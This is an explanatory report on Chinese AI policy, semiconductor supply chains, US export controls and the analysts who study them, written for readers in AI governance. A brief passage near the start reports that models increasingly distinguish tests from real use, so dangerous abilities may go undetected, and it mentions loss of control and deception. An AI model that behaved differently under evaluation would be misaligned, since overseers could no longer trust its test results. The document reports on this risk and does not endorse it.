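# Expertise on Chinese technology policy and semiconductors for AI safety and governance

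## What do Chinese technology policy and semiconductors have to do with AI safety?

AI safety is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, and AI governance is the related work of designing rules and institutions for it. People in both fields need to know about China because it is one of the main countries where companies build advanced AI. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai all train large general-purpose models there. A government that wants to limit the dangers of AI, or reach an agreement about them, has to know what Chinese rules require of these companies, how seriously the companies take severe risks, and how many advanced chips they can buy or make.

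Analysts of Chinese technology policy read laws, plans and standards and follow the institutions that write them. Semiconductor analysts study how companies make chips and what limits the supply.

### Frontier AI and its risks

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Because the boundary moves as models improve, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) defines it by capability and sets no threshold for model size. Its definition also includes agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little human intervention.

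Compute is the computing power used to train and run these models. The heaviest single use is pre-training, in which a model learns general patterns from enormous amounts of text, images and other data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al., 2026) puts the requirement for pre-training at tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months. Developers then refine the model with further training. Many recent models also need more compute when they are used, because they work through intermediate steps before they answer. Compute attracts so much attention in governance because it depends on physical chips, and governments can license the sale of chips far more easily than they can stop ideas from crossing borders.

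The severe risks from frontier AI are mainly misuse and loss of control. Misuse means using a model to do harm, such as attacking computer networks or developing a biological weapon. In 2025, several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons. Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that AI systems lacked the capabilities for this but were gaining relevant ones. They also reported that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous ability could go undetected before release.

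Chinese institutions discuss the same dangers but prioritize them differently. Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote for the World Internet Conference, which China's internet regulator hosts, and their contributors include staff of Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and Huawei. Under "catastrophic and existential risks" they list loss of control, deception, self-replication and the spread of dangerous capabilities. But they rank crime, false information and failures of critical systems as more pressing, and they omit military uses. The text is weak evidence of what the Chinese government thinks, because it disclaims any national position and one of its three leads works at Cambridge.

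AI risks that arise in one country can spread to others. Many developers publish open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. After release, the developer can't recall the model or monitor how people use it, and users can remove its safeguards fairly easily. An attacker in Europe can therefore get help from a model developed in Hangzhou or California. Even when a model stays in one country, computer attacks and pathogens created with its help can spread to others.

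Competition is a less direct link between China and AI safety. Sihao Huang, then a policy fellow at the research organisation RAND, told 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, in mid-2024 that the United States and China face a prisoner's dilemma in which both would prefer to be careful, but each may rush because it cannot trust the other to wait. Huang thought governments felt this pressure more than Western engineers did, because the engineers' real rivals were "down the streets". If so, a mistaken belief in Washington about how close China is to catching up can make AI development less safe.

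### From chip design to data centre

An AI chip is a processor built for the calculations of AI models, such as Nvidia's H100 or Huawei's Ascend series. American companies took 46 percent of the world's revenue from chip design, the first stage of making a chip, in 2021. That was more than double the share of the next country, according to *Can China's chip ambitions reshape the global tech landscape?* (Lee, 2026). Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon lead in designing AI chips. China also has designers, notably Huawei and Cambricon. They depend on design software, for which the American firms Cadence and Synopsys are the key suppliers, according to an archived overview by the think tank MacroPolo.

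A factory then builds the design in layers on a thin disc of silicon, the wafer. For each layer, a lithography machine prints the pattern with light. The older method, deep ultraviolet (DUV), uses light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres, and its immersion version adds a film of water under the lens to focus the light further. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres and prints finer patterns in fewer steps. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes EUV machines, and export restrictions keep them out of China. Chinese factories can still produce small features with DUV by printing a layer in several passes, but each extra pass may be misaligned, so more of the chips come out defective.

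Lithography is one of China's two most serious weaknesses. Lee relays reports that China has begun mass-producing its own immersion DUV machines, but *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) puts output at five machines a year, compared with ASML's 130. It also describes a Chinese EUV prototype that has yet to produce a chip. Chinese toolmakers do far better in etching and deposition, the steps that remove and add material.

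Most of the factories belong to foundries, companies that make chips to other firms' designs. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that Taiwan's TSMC has about 90 percent of the world's capacity for making the most advanced chips. China's leading foundry, SMIC, makes Huawei's processors. Huawei's Kirin 9030 Pro, released in late 2025, was the most advanced chip made in China at the time, and the consultancy SemiAnalysis compared its performance to that of a three-year-old flagship phone.

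China's other serious weakness is high-bandwidth memory (HBM). An AI processor spends much of its time waiting for data, and HBM shortens the wait by stacking memory chips beside the processor. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States sell almost all HBM, with 50, 33 and 18 percent of revenue respectively in the second quarter of 2026. China's hope is the memory maker CXMT. *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026) relays a Reuters report that only 20 to 30 percent of CXMT's output of HBM3E, an advanced type, meets specifications, compared with about 70 percent at SK Hynix. A manufacturer has to make about 1.4 units for each one it can sell at a yield of 70 percent, and four at 25 percent.

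Even basic facts about Chinese HBM are hard to establish. The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reports that CXMT was already producing HBM3E in small quantities, whereas Reuters's sources said in late October 2026 that the company had sent out samples and would begin limited production within two months. A month later, *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) found no Chinese manufacturer producing HBM in volume, although Huawei was shipping its own HBM without naming the manufacturer. An analyst estimating how many AI chips China can make has to decide how to account for this HBM without knowing who makes it.

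In the packaging stage, a manufacturer joins the processor and memory into one unit. Leading AI chips need a dense form of packaging that places both side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring, and TSMC dominates this too. MacroPolo rates China as stronger in packaging than in fabrication, thanks to firms such as JCET, and puts its share of the world market at a quarter. That figure covers all kinds of packaging and testing, so it does not measure how well Chinese firms can do dense packaging.

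Finished chips go into servers in data centres, which need fast connections, cooling and a lot of electricity. China has traditionally been strong in construction. Since 2021 the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning agency, has run a project to link computing centres nationwide and move more computing to the west, where land and power are cheaper. According to MERICS's *China's AI development model in an era of technological deglobalization*, one part of this network combines different kinds of domestic and foreign chips to get more out of a limited stock.

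A chipmaker needs all of these inputs, so its output is limited by whichever is scarcest, and that changes over time. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) identifies packaging as the world's main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025, and memory after that. In 2025 the four big American designers bought over 90 percent of the HBM and dense packaging by value, but only about 12 percent of the advanced processor output, so an analyst who tracked only processor factories that year would have missed the constraint.

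### Export controls

Export controls are government rules that require a licence to send certain goods, software or technology abroad. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers those on chips. In 2019 it put Huawei on the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations to which exports require a licence that BIS often refuses. In October 2022 it went beyond single companies and restricted exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China as a whole. A year later it widened the technical limits to cover Nvidia's A800 and H800 chips, which had fallen outside the first version, and extended licence requirements to 43 more countries to stop chips reaching China indirectly. It added controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in December 2024. Epoch AI estimates that Samsung alone shipped seven million stacks of HBM to Chinese customers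 that month, after which the legal trade all but stopped. Popa reports that Chinese firms have since looked for HBM through unofficial channels, at up to several times the usual price. The movement of controlled goods to an unlicensed buyer is called diversion. A company can also avoid importing chips by renting computing power over a network from a data centre in another country, which is called remote access.

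### Who makes Chinese AI policy

The Chinese Communist Party stands above the state. Its commissions set political direction, and Party committees sit inside the ministries. The State Council, China's cabinet, issues the large development plans, among them the New Generation AI Development Plan of 2017 and the AI+ initiative of 2025, which promotes the use of AI across the economy. The agencies below it write nearly all the regulations. Matt Sheehan, an American analyst of Chinese AI policy, mapped these bodies after Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to begin a government dialogue on AI. The table draws on the map in Sheehan, in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*

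| Body | Role in AI policy |
|---|---|
| Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) | Main author and enforcer of binding AI rules; runs model registration and testing before release; also the office of a Party commission |
| National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) | Economic planning; computing infrastructure; leads the AI+ initiative; coordinates AI policy across ministries |
| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) | Industrial uses of AI; technical support for CAC rules; parent of CAICT, a think tank that tests models |
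| Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) | Research strategy and funding; since 2023 also the office of the Party's science and technology commission |
| Ministry of Commerce | China's own export controls |
| Ministry of Foreign Affairs | AI diplomacy, coordinated by its arms control department |
| Ministries of Public Security and State Security | Law enforcement; testing related to cyber vulnerabilities |
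| TC260 | Standards committee under the CAC; writes the technical detail behind regulations |
| China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) | Network of existing institutions that China presents as its counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes |

An organisation chart like this can mislead because the division of labour keeps changing. MOST dominated the early years and pushed for compulsory ethics reviews of AI research, but MIIT and nine other institutions issued the final measures in April 2026, according to aisafetychina's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. Such joint authorship is common. MIIT's *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* lists the CAC, the NDRC and the education ministry among its co-authors. Some roles are not public. Sheehan writes that Party leaders gave the NDRC its coordinating task after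 ChatGPT's debut without announcing it, and he could not confirm how the coordination works.

The CAC's purpose has shifted as well. For most of the past five years it tested models chiefly for politically unwelcome content. In 2025 TC260 and a cybersecurity body under the CAC published a framework that gives considerable space to extreme risks, including loss of human control, and TC260 has since set up a working group on AI safety. *AI Safety in China #26* interprets the new group as a sign that AI safety is becoming a higher priority, but the group is not a regulator with the power to stop a dangerous model. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* concludes that Beijing has no clearly empowered body for judging frontier risks and that Washington has much the same gap. How far any of these documents binds a company depends on the document's legal form.

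Local governments matter more in Chinese AI policy than outsiders tend to expect of a centralised state. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes 2017 to early 2020 as a rush in which central and local authorities promoted AI with little regulation. The governments of Guangdong province and the city of Shenzhen founded Peng Cheng Lab in 2018, which later supplied infrastructure for Huawei's language models. By March 2023, more than 30 cities were building or planning computing centres for AI. Beijing did not always approve of the results, and the head of the new National Data Administration warned local officials against "blind and disorderly" construction.

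### Three kinds of knowledge

An analyst in this field needs to know the Chinese language, Chinese institutions, semiconductors, and AI risk. The word anquan (安全) means both "safety" and "security", and an English translator has to pick one, so a reader of the translation may mistake a rule about political content for a rule about dangerous models. An analyst who knows the institutions can tell whether the body that issued a text has the power to enforce it, and one who understands semiconductors can judge whether a company's production claims are physically plausible. To connect this knowledge to safety, the analyst also needs to know which abilities in a model would be dangerous and how much compute they take to develop.

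Suppose an official asks whether a certain Chinese company could train a model next year to match a certain American one. Assume, purely for illustration, that the training takes 10^26 operations, that each chip can perform 10^15 operations per second, that the company achieves 40 percent of this in practice, and that the run lasts 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds. The number of chips is the total number of operations divided by what one chip completes in that time:

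10^26 ÷ (10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 million) ≈ 32,000 chips

A semiconductor specialist would correct the inputs first. If the domestic chips do half as much useful work, the company needs 64,000 of them. At eight stacks of HBM per chip, they would require about half a million stacks, a small fraction of what Samsung is thought to have shipped to China in December 2024. So the answer seems to be yes for China as a whole, provided that enough of that stock remains and suits the chips, but the official asked about one company.

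Working out who gets the chips is a job for a China specialist. In 2024 Huang observed that Chinese compute was spread across many firms, each training its own model, although an outsider might have expected the state to pool it for one large run. Whether that still holds for the company in question depends on its ties to state laboratories, local subsidies, and what it can rent abroad. But a China specialist who doesn't understand hardware could easily count a newly announced computing centre as 64,000 usable chips, when the building may hold several incompatible types or no chips yet.

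Someone who studies AI risk would first question the 10^26 figure. A better training method might halve it, in which case 32,000 of even the slower domestic chips would be enough. The company might also start from an open-weight model and skip most of the pre-training. "Match" is also ambiguous, because a model can trail the American one on most tests and still be as good at finding flaws in software, which may be the ability that worried the official. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, which Graylin, Triolo and colleagues wrote after visiting China's main AI conference, called the compute constraints real but described an industry that was adapting around them. A specialist in AI risk can explain why such adaptation matters, but cannot tell from that knowledge alone whether the company has the chips or which agency could make it wait.

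## Who analyses Chinese AI policy and chips today?

Most of the public analysis in English comes from policy institutes in Washington, smaller groups that work on AI governance, and firms and nonprofits that study chips and computing. Concordia AI reports on Chinese AI safety from Beijing, and a few translators and newsletter writers supply documents that many of the others read. All of them know part of the subject well and have funders, clients or hosts whose interests can affect which questions they ask.

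### Policy institutes

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University has the widest mix of skills. Its interim director, Helen Toner, writes in CSET's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) that the center has built its staff from the start around data skills, foreign languages, national security experience and technical knowledge. In 2025 one team reviewed nearly 3,000 AI-related contract awards to identify the companies that supply the Chinese military. Two CSET analysts, Cole McFaul and Sam Bresnick, used the center's data to argue that China's private firms and military already work together on a large scale. Their colleagues William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang study how China acquires foreign technology and the routes its researchers are taking toward artificial general intelligence.

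CSET also employs chip specialists, including Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, who assessed five ways of checking where exported AI chips end up. Feldgoise explains the results in Tavenner's interview *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026). Only two methods were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable: sending inspectors, and timing how long a signal takes to travel between the chip and trusted servers. The three then simulated more than ten million scenarios, and inspectors never found more diverted chips per dollar than signal timing did. This kind of work requires an understanding of both the hardware and the export rules.

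CSET's main funder in its early years was Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a foundation whose concerns include the risks of advanced AI. CSET was founded in 2019, and its total funding passed $100 million within about two years. A $42 million grant from the foundation gave it enough to run through 2025, and it has kept publishing since. Under CSET's *Funding Policy*, questions from policymakers help to set the research agenda, and Congress follows its work closely. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, gave the main speech at a conference on the military contracts, and the findings informed congressional oversight of chip exports. Alan Estevez, who ran BIS when it imposed the controls of October 2022, sits on CSET's advisory board. These ties probably mean that CSET spends more effort on what the Chinese military buys than on how Chinese companies test their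 models for dangerous abilities, but they don't make the contract data wrong.

The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace is stronger on institutions than on hardware. Matt Sheehan's studies for Carnegie trace Chinese regulations to the officials, scholars and companies that shaped them, and Scott Singer works on China's role in global AI governance. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) examines how CnAISDA came about.

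Analysts at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) and the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) usually approach China from the side of US security policy. *Red Lines* (Remler, 2026), written for CNAS, examines the national security risks of Chinese advanced AI. Daniel Remler previously led AI policy in a State Department technology office and, before that, was a journalist at The Economist. At CSIS, *New Export Controls on Remote Access* (Kurland, 2026) covers a Commerce Department rule on Chinese use of rented chips, and came out in the month the department issued the rule. Both institutes accept money from companies and governments. RAND earns most of its revenue from US government contracts, and the Council on Foreign Relations writes for much the same officials as the others. A likely problem with institutes like these is that analysts who come from government,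 or hope to return to it, take the aims of US policy as given and argue only about the means. This is a more likely problem than favours to particular donors, which worry outsiders most.

The Brookings Institution has unusual access to China. Since October 2019, it has held 14 rounds of a track-two dialogue (unofficial talks between experts) on AI and international security with Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS). Chinese experts in those meetings give explanations of their country's policy that participants could not get from documents. But Brookings needs its partners to keep coming, so its scholars have a reason to be tactful. Brookings' podcast is more visible and is for general listeners. In the June 2026 episode *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?*, Ryan Hass asked Kyle Chan and R. David Edelman why the two countries have approached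 AI so differently.

The Mercator Institute for China Studies (MERICS) in Berlin is Europe's leading think tank on China. In March 2021 China imposed sanctions on it that forbid travel to the country and business with it, according to 80,000 Hours' *China-related AI safety and governance*. The sanctions were a response to European measures against Chinese officials. MERICS analysts have less to lose by being blunt than analysts who can still travel there, but they have fewer chances to ask a Chinese official what a document means.

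### AI governance groups

The AI governance groups start from the risks of frontier AI and study China where it affects those risks. Karson Elmgren is a China specialist at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank. He has a degree in Chinese and has worked at RAND, CSET and OpenAI, according to his IAPS profile. Around the time of the Trump–Xi summit in May 2026, Kelly, Beall and Elmgren wrote in *Ahead of Beijing* that the two governments could work together on the danger of losing control of AI. They were promoting this policy as well as analysing it, and planned to pursue the idea at the World AI Conference in Shanghai that July.

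IAPS accepts no money from for-profit organisations, according to its *Governance*. This rules out financial pressure from AI companies but leaves the institute dependent on a few philanthropists. Good Ventures' *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy* (2025) records one grant of $11.5 million over two years, which Open Philanthropy recommended in April 2025.

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) is larger, and its China expertise comes mostly from people who work elsewhere. GovAI's *Team* page lists Toner and Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who studies Chinese AI, as board members, and Brian Tse of Concordia AI as an affiliate. Lennart Heim, a compute specialist at RAND, is an adjunct fellow. GovAI's own work often deals with China through American policy. *Export Controls and Export Promotion*, a paper featured on its home page, concerns how Washington tries to keep its lead in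 AI. Four of the group's 26 affiliates and adjunct fellows work at Google DeepMind. These ties give GovAI's researchers a good view of thinking at a leading AI company, and perhaps make them slower to criticise one.

At Oxford, Kayla Blomquist and Scott Singer founded the Oxford China Policy Lab. Blomquist served as a US diplomat in China, studied at Peking University and speaks fluent Mandarin, according to a 2024 Just Security profile. The university's Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative also has a China group. Its *China AI Governance* calls research on China's AI industry and its governance "scarce", and work that turns such research into practical proposals even scarcer. The initiative hopes to fill this gap, so it has some interest in the gap looking large.

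### Concordia AI in Beijing

Concordia AI covers Chinese safety work in more detail than any Western group, but it does not specialise in chips. It publishes the newsletter *AI Safety in China* and a survey, *State of AI Safety in China*, which had a new edition in 2025. Its staff combine Chinese training with a background in AI governance. According to their DigiChina profiles, Kwan Yee Ng took a master's degree at Peking University and was previously a research fellow at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, while Jason Zhou studied at Tsinghua and then researched Chinese data and technology policy for the US-China Business Council in Beijing. Emmie Hine, an affiliate, has a degree in computer science and Chinese and writes the fortnightly *China AI Bulletin*, according to the June 2026 forum *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* on ChinaFile.

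Concordia promotes international cooperation on AI safety, which looks more worthwhile the more seriously China takes the risks. Carnegie Council's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), an interview with Tse and Ng, opens with the message that AI safety is "much more advanced in China than is generally appreciated". That may well be true, but Concordia's staff also have to keep working in Beijing, where they depend on good relations with officials and researchers. They are more reliable on what a Chinese document contains than on whether the officials behind it will act on it.

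Groups outside China can be just as selective. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, which regards advanced AI as a threat to human survival, compiled *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) to show that Chinese leaders want to coordinate. It quotes President Xi Jinping's call for measures "to forestall loss of control". A collection of this kind leaves out statements about beating the United States. Someone who read only MIRI on China and someone who read only Remler could form opposite opinions without either reading anything false.

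### Translators and newsletters

Jeffrey Ding has pointed out that Western news about AI is quickly translated for Chinese readers, while much less is translated the other way. His newsletter ChinAI, which translates Chinese writing on AI, is one attempt to correct this. Others are DigiChina, a project at Stanford University, and CSET's translations of official documents. All three appear throughout *China x AI Reference list*, which Wagner, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) compiled as volunteers. In 2025 DigiChina asked several scholars for short interpretations of an April session on AI held by the Politburo, the Party's top decision-making body. That year Ding also revisited three Chinese safety benchmarks to see whether their makers had abandoned them.

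The people who run these translation projects read Chinese and often know Chinese institutions well. They have little money, and their main bias is in which documents they choose, because a translator with time for one document a week picks one that readers will find striking. A routine notice about who may apply for a research grant can go untranslated even when it reveals more about priorities.

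ChinaTalk, Jordan Schneider's newsletter and podcast, covers chips and policy and has readers in Washington and the AI industry. In the 2023 issue *AI Competition*, Schneider shared a GovAI job advertisement and wrote that the field "really needs more China expertise". Bill Drexel described the consequences of this shortage in the same issue, writing that AI safety advocates were citing China's new AI rules to reassure American lawmakers that regulation would not hand China the lead. People who knew China replied that the authorities there apply laws flexibly and put the Party's interests first, and many policymakers concluded that the safety advocates were naive. Drexel thought each side misunderstood the other. Elmgren and Blomquist are among the few people who have since worked on both sides.

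### Chip and compute analysts

The people who estimate how many chips China has, and how many it can make, work mainly for commercial firms or for nonprofits that specialise in data. Rhodium Group has 70 researchers, who also cover energy and climate, and its clients include governments, companies, financial firms and philanthropies. Its *Recursive Self-Denial* (December 2026), by Reva Goujon and Ben Reynolds, compares how much computing power China would have under looser and tighter US controls. According to their Rhodium profiles, Reynolds has a master's degree in China studies and advised clients on AI hardware before joining the firm, and Goujon runs client relations for the team that advises companies on China. Companies with money at stake mostly want to know what Washington and Beijing will do next. Goujon and Reynolds discuss the danger of AI that builds its own successors as one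 of the forces behind US policy, but they do not try to judge how great that danger is.

SemiAnalysis sells research on chips and data centres to investors and to companies in the industry. Its analysts have the most detailed engineering knowledge in the field. Customers pay to learn things before others in the market do, so outsiders can't always see the data behind a published figure.

Epoch AI, a nonprofit, publishes much more of its working and takes no position on policy. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists grants from Coefficient Giving totalling about $48 million since June 2022, including $22.7 million in October 2026. It also lists work for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI, the hedge fund Bridgewater and the British government. Epoch AI prefers projects over which it keeps editorial control. Its diversified portfolio includes semiconductor and AI stocks, so it has a financial stake in an industry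 whose output it estimates.

In *Covert Compute*, Kondi (2026) of the research nonprofit C4ADS combined Chinese government records with Southeast Asian trade data and company registers to identify three routes by which restricted Nvidia chips probably reach users in China, including purchases by universities. Kondi also traced the ownership of a large chip importer that American authorities were already looking into. This work required both the ability to read Chinese and knowledge of which chips the rules restrict.

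Coefficient Giving has paid for much of the work at CSET, IAPS and Epoch AI, three groups that readers might take for independent checks on one another. There is no sign that it dictates their findings. But a funder worried about advanced AI will tend to support people who think frontier models and compute matter most. A scholar who believes that the use of ordinary AI in Chinese factories matters more would have to look for money elsewhere.

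### How many people do this work?

80,000 Hours roughly estimates that fewer than 100 people worldwide work full-time on AI governance and are trying to improve coordination between China and the West, a narrower group than the whole field. The estimate combines two guesses, that fewer than 1,000 people work full-time on AI governance and that fewer than 10 percent of them are trying to improve this coordination. 80,000 Hours then restates the upper limit as "around 100" people as of 2021.

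The evidence for the 10 percent is a count from October 2021, when three of the 60 staff at GovAI and the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings AI companies together with other organisations, were working on topics related to China. That is 5 percent, or 50 people in a field of 1,000. Because the sample is so small, anything from about 1 to 14 percent is statistically plausible, or roughly 10 to 140 people, and the two organisations may not resemble the rest of the field. The count also included anyone working on China, whereas the estimate covers only coordination, so the estimate should exclude a CSET analyst who reads Chinese military contracts but include someone who organises dialogues without knowing Chinese. 80,000 Hours has since added events from 2025 to the guide, so a reader could easily mistake the old headcount for a new one.

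It is hard to identify China specialists from staff pages. In November 2026, GovAI listed 60 staff, 27 of them in research posts, excluding research managers and an editor. None had China in their job title, but hardly any titles named a subject, so this doesn't show that nobody there works on China. A background in the subject can be just as misleading. Nicole Wong researched Chinese AI governance before joining GovAI, where she helps run its fellowships.

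Publications give a slightly better idea. The database in IAPS's *Research and News* has ten items under "international governance & China", nine under compute governance and 17 under policy and standards. The first category also covers every other international subject, so the ten items are not necessarily all about China.

### Which subjects get attention

US export controls attract the most analysts by far. CSET, CSIS, Rhodium and C4ADS all published on them in the second half of 2026, and newsletters follow every change. There is also solid work on China's published AI regulations. Wagner and colleagues could choose among Sheehan, the legal scholars Angela Zhang and Jeremy Daum, Concordia AI and several newsletters for that topic.

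Far fewer analysts work on questions that require original data. Tavenner names only two groups, Epoch AI and CNAS, that have built statistical models of how many chips smugglers bring into China. Detailed tracking of safety work at Chinese companies comes largely from Concordia. In mid-2025, Wagner and colleagues knew of no systematic study of either China's spending on AI safety or its national AI "mega-project", although people who follow such mega-projects estimate that each receives around 50 billion yuan.

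Analysts who agree may not have reached their views independently. Wagner and colleagues thanked Oliver Guest, Jason Zhou and Jeffrey Ding for comments on drafts of their list. Guest and Ding also wrote works on the list, and many more come from Zhou's employer, Concordia. This overlap is normal in a small field, but a mistake one of them makes about a Chinese institution can spread through several publications before anyone outside the circle checks it.

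Few people combine all the kinds of knowledge that the field needs. The table shows what the published biographies of ten analysts mention. A dash means only that the biography does not mention that kind of knowledge.

| Analyst | Organisation | China | Chips | AI risk and governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karson Elmgren | IAPS | Degree in Chinese | – | Worked at OpenAI; writes on loss of control |
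| Kwan Yee Ng | Concordia AI | Master's from Peking University | – | Research at the Future of Humanity Institute |
| Jason Zhou | Concordia AI | Master's from Tsinghua; policy research in Beijing | – | International AI safety governance |
| Emmie Hine | Concordia AI (affiliate) | Degree in computer science and Chinese | – | Doctorate on AI governance |
| Kayla Blomquist | Oxford China Policy Lab | Former diplomat in China; fluent Mandarin | – | Former GovAI fellow |
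| Scott Singer | Carnegie | Research on Chinese AI | – | Global AI governance |
| Daniel Remler | CNAS | – | – | AI policy at the State Department |
| Ben Reynolds | Rhodium Group | Master's in China studies | Electronics industry consultant | – |
| Sihao Huang | RAND (in 2024) | Year of study in Beijing | Semiconductor policy | AI governance |
| Alvin Graylin | Asia Society; Stanford | Long career in China and the US | Work in the semiconductor industry | AI policy |

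Two of the ten have an entry in every column. Huang spent a year in Beijing studying industrial policy before working on semiconductors at RAND, according to his 80,000 Hours interview. Alvin W. Graylin has more than 35 years of experience in AI, chips and related industries, according to his Cipher Brief profile. These ten are not a random sample, and short biographies leave out a lot. The chips column is still the emptiest, even though several of the ten work on policies that depend on how many chips China has.

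Most organisations address this by forming teams of specialists. For their account of the 2026 Shanghai conference, Graylin and colleagues divided computing, governance, safety, business and data among several writers, one of whom, Kristy Loke, came from a training programme in AI safety research. CSET can form such teams from its own staff. Smaller groups have to bring in people from outside, as Singer did for the CnAISDA study, which he wrote with two researchers who have both published through IAPS.

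## How do analysts read Chinese AI regulation, and where do they disagree?

Chinese authorities publish many documents about AI, most of which do not bind companies. When a new one appears, analysts first establish what kind of document it is, because a warning about AI escaping human control carries more weight in a law than in a professor's proposal. Analysts mostly agree about a document's legal force, but they disagree more about why the authorities wrote it.

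### From national laws to expert drafts

The table lists the main kinds of document, starting with the highest legal rank.

| Document | Issuer | Force for a company | Example in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law (法) | National People's Congress (NPC), the legislature, or its Standing Committee | Binding; can create any penalty | Cybersecurity Law |
| Administrative regulation (条例) | State Council | Binding; can create any penalty short of detention | Regulation on network data security |
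| Departmental measures or provisions (办法, 规定) | Ministries and agencies such as the CAC | Binding; can create only warnings and limited fines, but can invoke penalties in existing laws | Generative AI measures of 2023 |
| Mandatory standard (GB) | National standards authorities | Binding | Labels on AI-generated content |
| Recommended standard (GB/T) | National standards authorities, often from a TC260 draft | Voluntary, unless a regulator relies on it | Basic security requirements for generative AI |
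| Plan or opinions | State Council or ministries | Directs officials; reaches companies through funding and later rules | AI+ initiative |
| Framework or practice guide | Technical bodies such as TC260 | None | AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 |
| Expert draft | Scholars | None | Model Artificial Intelligence Law |

A document's title is a useful clue to whether it is binding, but it can mislead. Companies must obey "interim" and "trial" measures from the day they take effect, although the names sound tentative. In July 2026 the CAC released a draft Anti-Cyberbullying Law that, according to the legal publisher Conventus Law, would make network providers monitor AI content. Despite its title, the draft binds nobody until the legislature adopts it. Adoption is easy to check because lawmakers vote and the president then signs an order to promulgate the law.

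A careful reader therefore looks for an effective date, the words "draft for comment" (征求意见稿), and an article on penalties. The reader also checks the verbs, because yingdang (应当, "shall") creates a duty and guli (鼓励, "encourage") does not.

A high-ranking legal text can contain few specific requirements. Article 20, a recent addition to the national Cybersecurity Law, requires the state to support AI innovation and to strengthen ethical governance and security supervision, but Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance* notes that it sets no detailed duties for companies. TC260's practice guides are very detailed, but the law firm Morrison Foerster classes them as guidance. Even a recommended standard can become compulsory in practice if a regulator uses it to decide which products may go on sale.

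Party documents fall outside this ranking. In July 2024 the Party's Central Committee called for a system to supervise AI safety. No court could fine a company for ignoring that call, but officials take such instructions seriously because their jobs can depend on it, so it may matter more than many regulations.

### The law as of December 2026

China still has no comprehensive AI law. The State Council announced in 2023 that it would work towards one, according to DigiChina's *Analyzing an Expert Proposal for China’s Artificial Intelligence Law* (2023). MoFo Tech's *AI Trends For 2026* says observers once expected the law in 2024. The NPC included AI legislation in its work plans for 2025 and 2026 but, according to Legal 500, has not published an official draft. The Model Artificial Intelligence Law, written by a team led by the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, shows what influential scholars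 would like the law to contain. Foreign readers sometimes mistake such proposals for government drafts.

China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026) stated in July that China intended to speed up work on AI legislation. At its November meeting, however, the Standing Committee adopted laws on subjects including cross-border corruption and Antarctic activities, but none on AI. It did ratify an agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026).

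For now, AI provisions enter Chinese law through laws on other subjects and through agency rules. A draft revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law has a chapter on autonomous vehicles, as Xinhua's *China mulls road safety law revisions, law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reported in August. New measures cover chatbots that imitate human companions and require those with a million registered users to undergo a security assessment by the CAC, according to Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026).

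### The generative AI measures of 2023

The CAC and six other agencies issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services in July 2023. The measures took effect on 15 August and were China's first rules specifically for generative AI, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in China*. They apply to services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. A company that develops a model but does not offer it to the public there is exempt.

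Providers of services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice include almost any popular chatbot, must carry out a security assessment and file with the CAC. The measures give little detail on how to do this. The practical instructions are in TC260-003, a technical document that TC260 published in February 2024 and that became the basis for a recommended national standard in 2025.

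Under the 2024 document, the company first tests itself. Its staff check a random sample of at least 4,000 items from the training data, and at least 96 percent must be acceptable. They then write at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 listed risks and put a random 1,000 of them to the model, which must answer at least 90 percent acceptably. The model must also refuse at least 95 percent of a set of forbidden questions, but no more than 5 percent of a set it should answer. The second set includes questions about China's political system and history, so a company cannot pass by making its model refuse to discuss politics.

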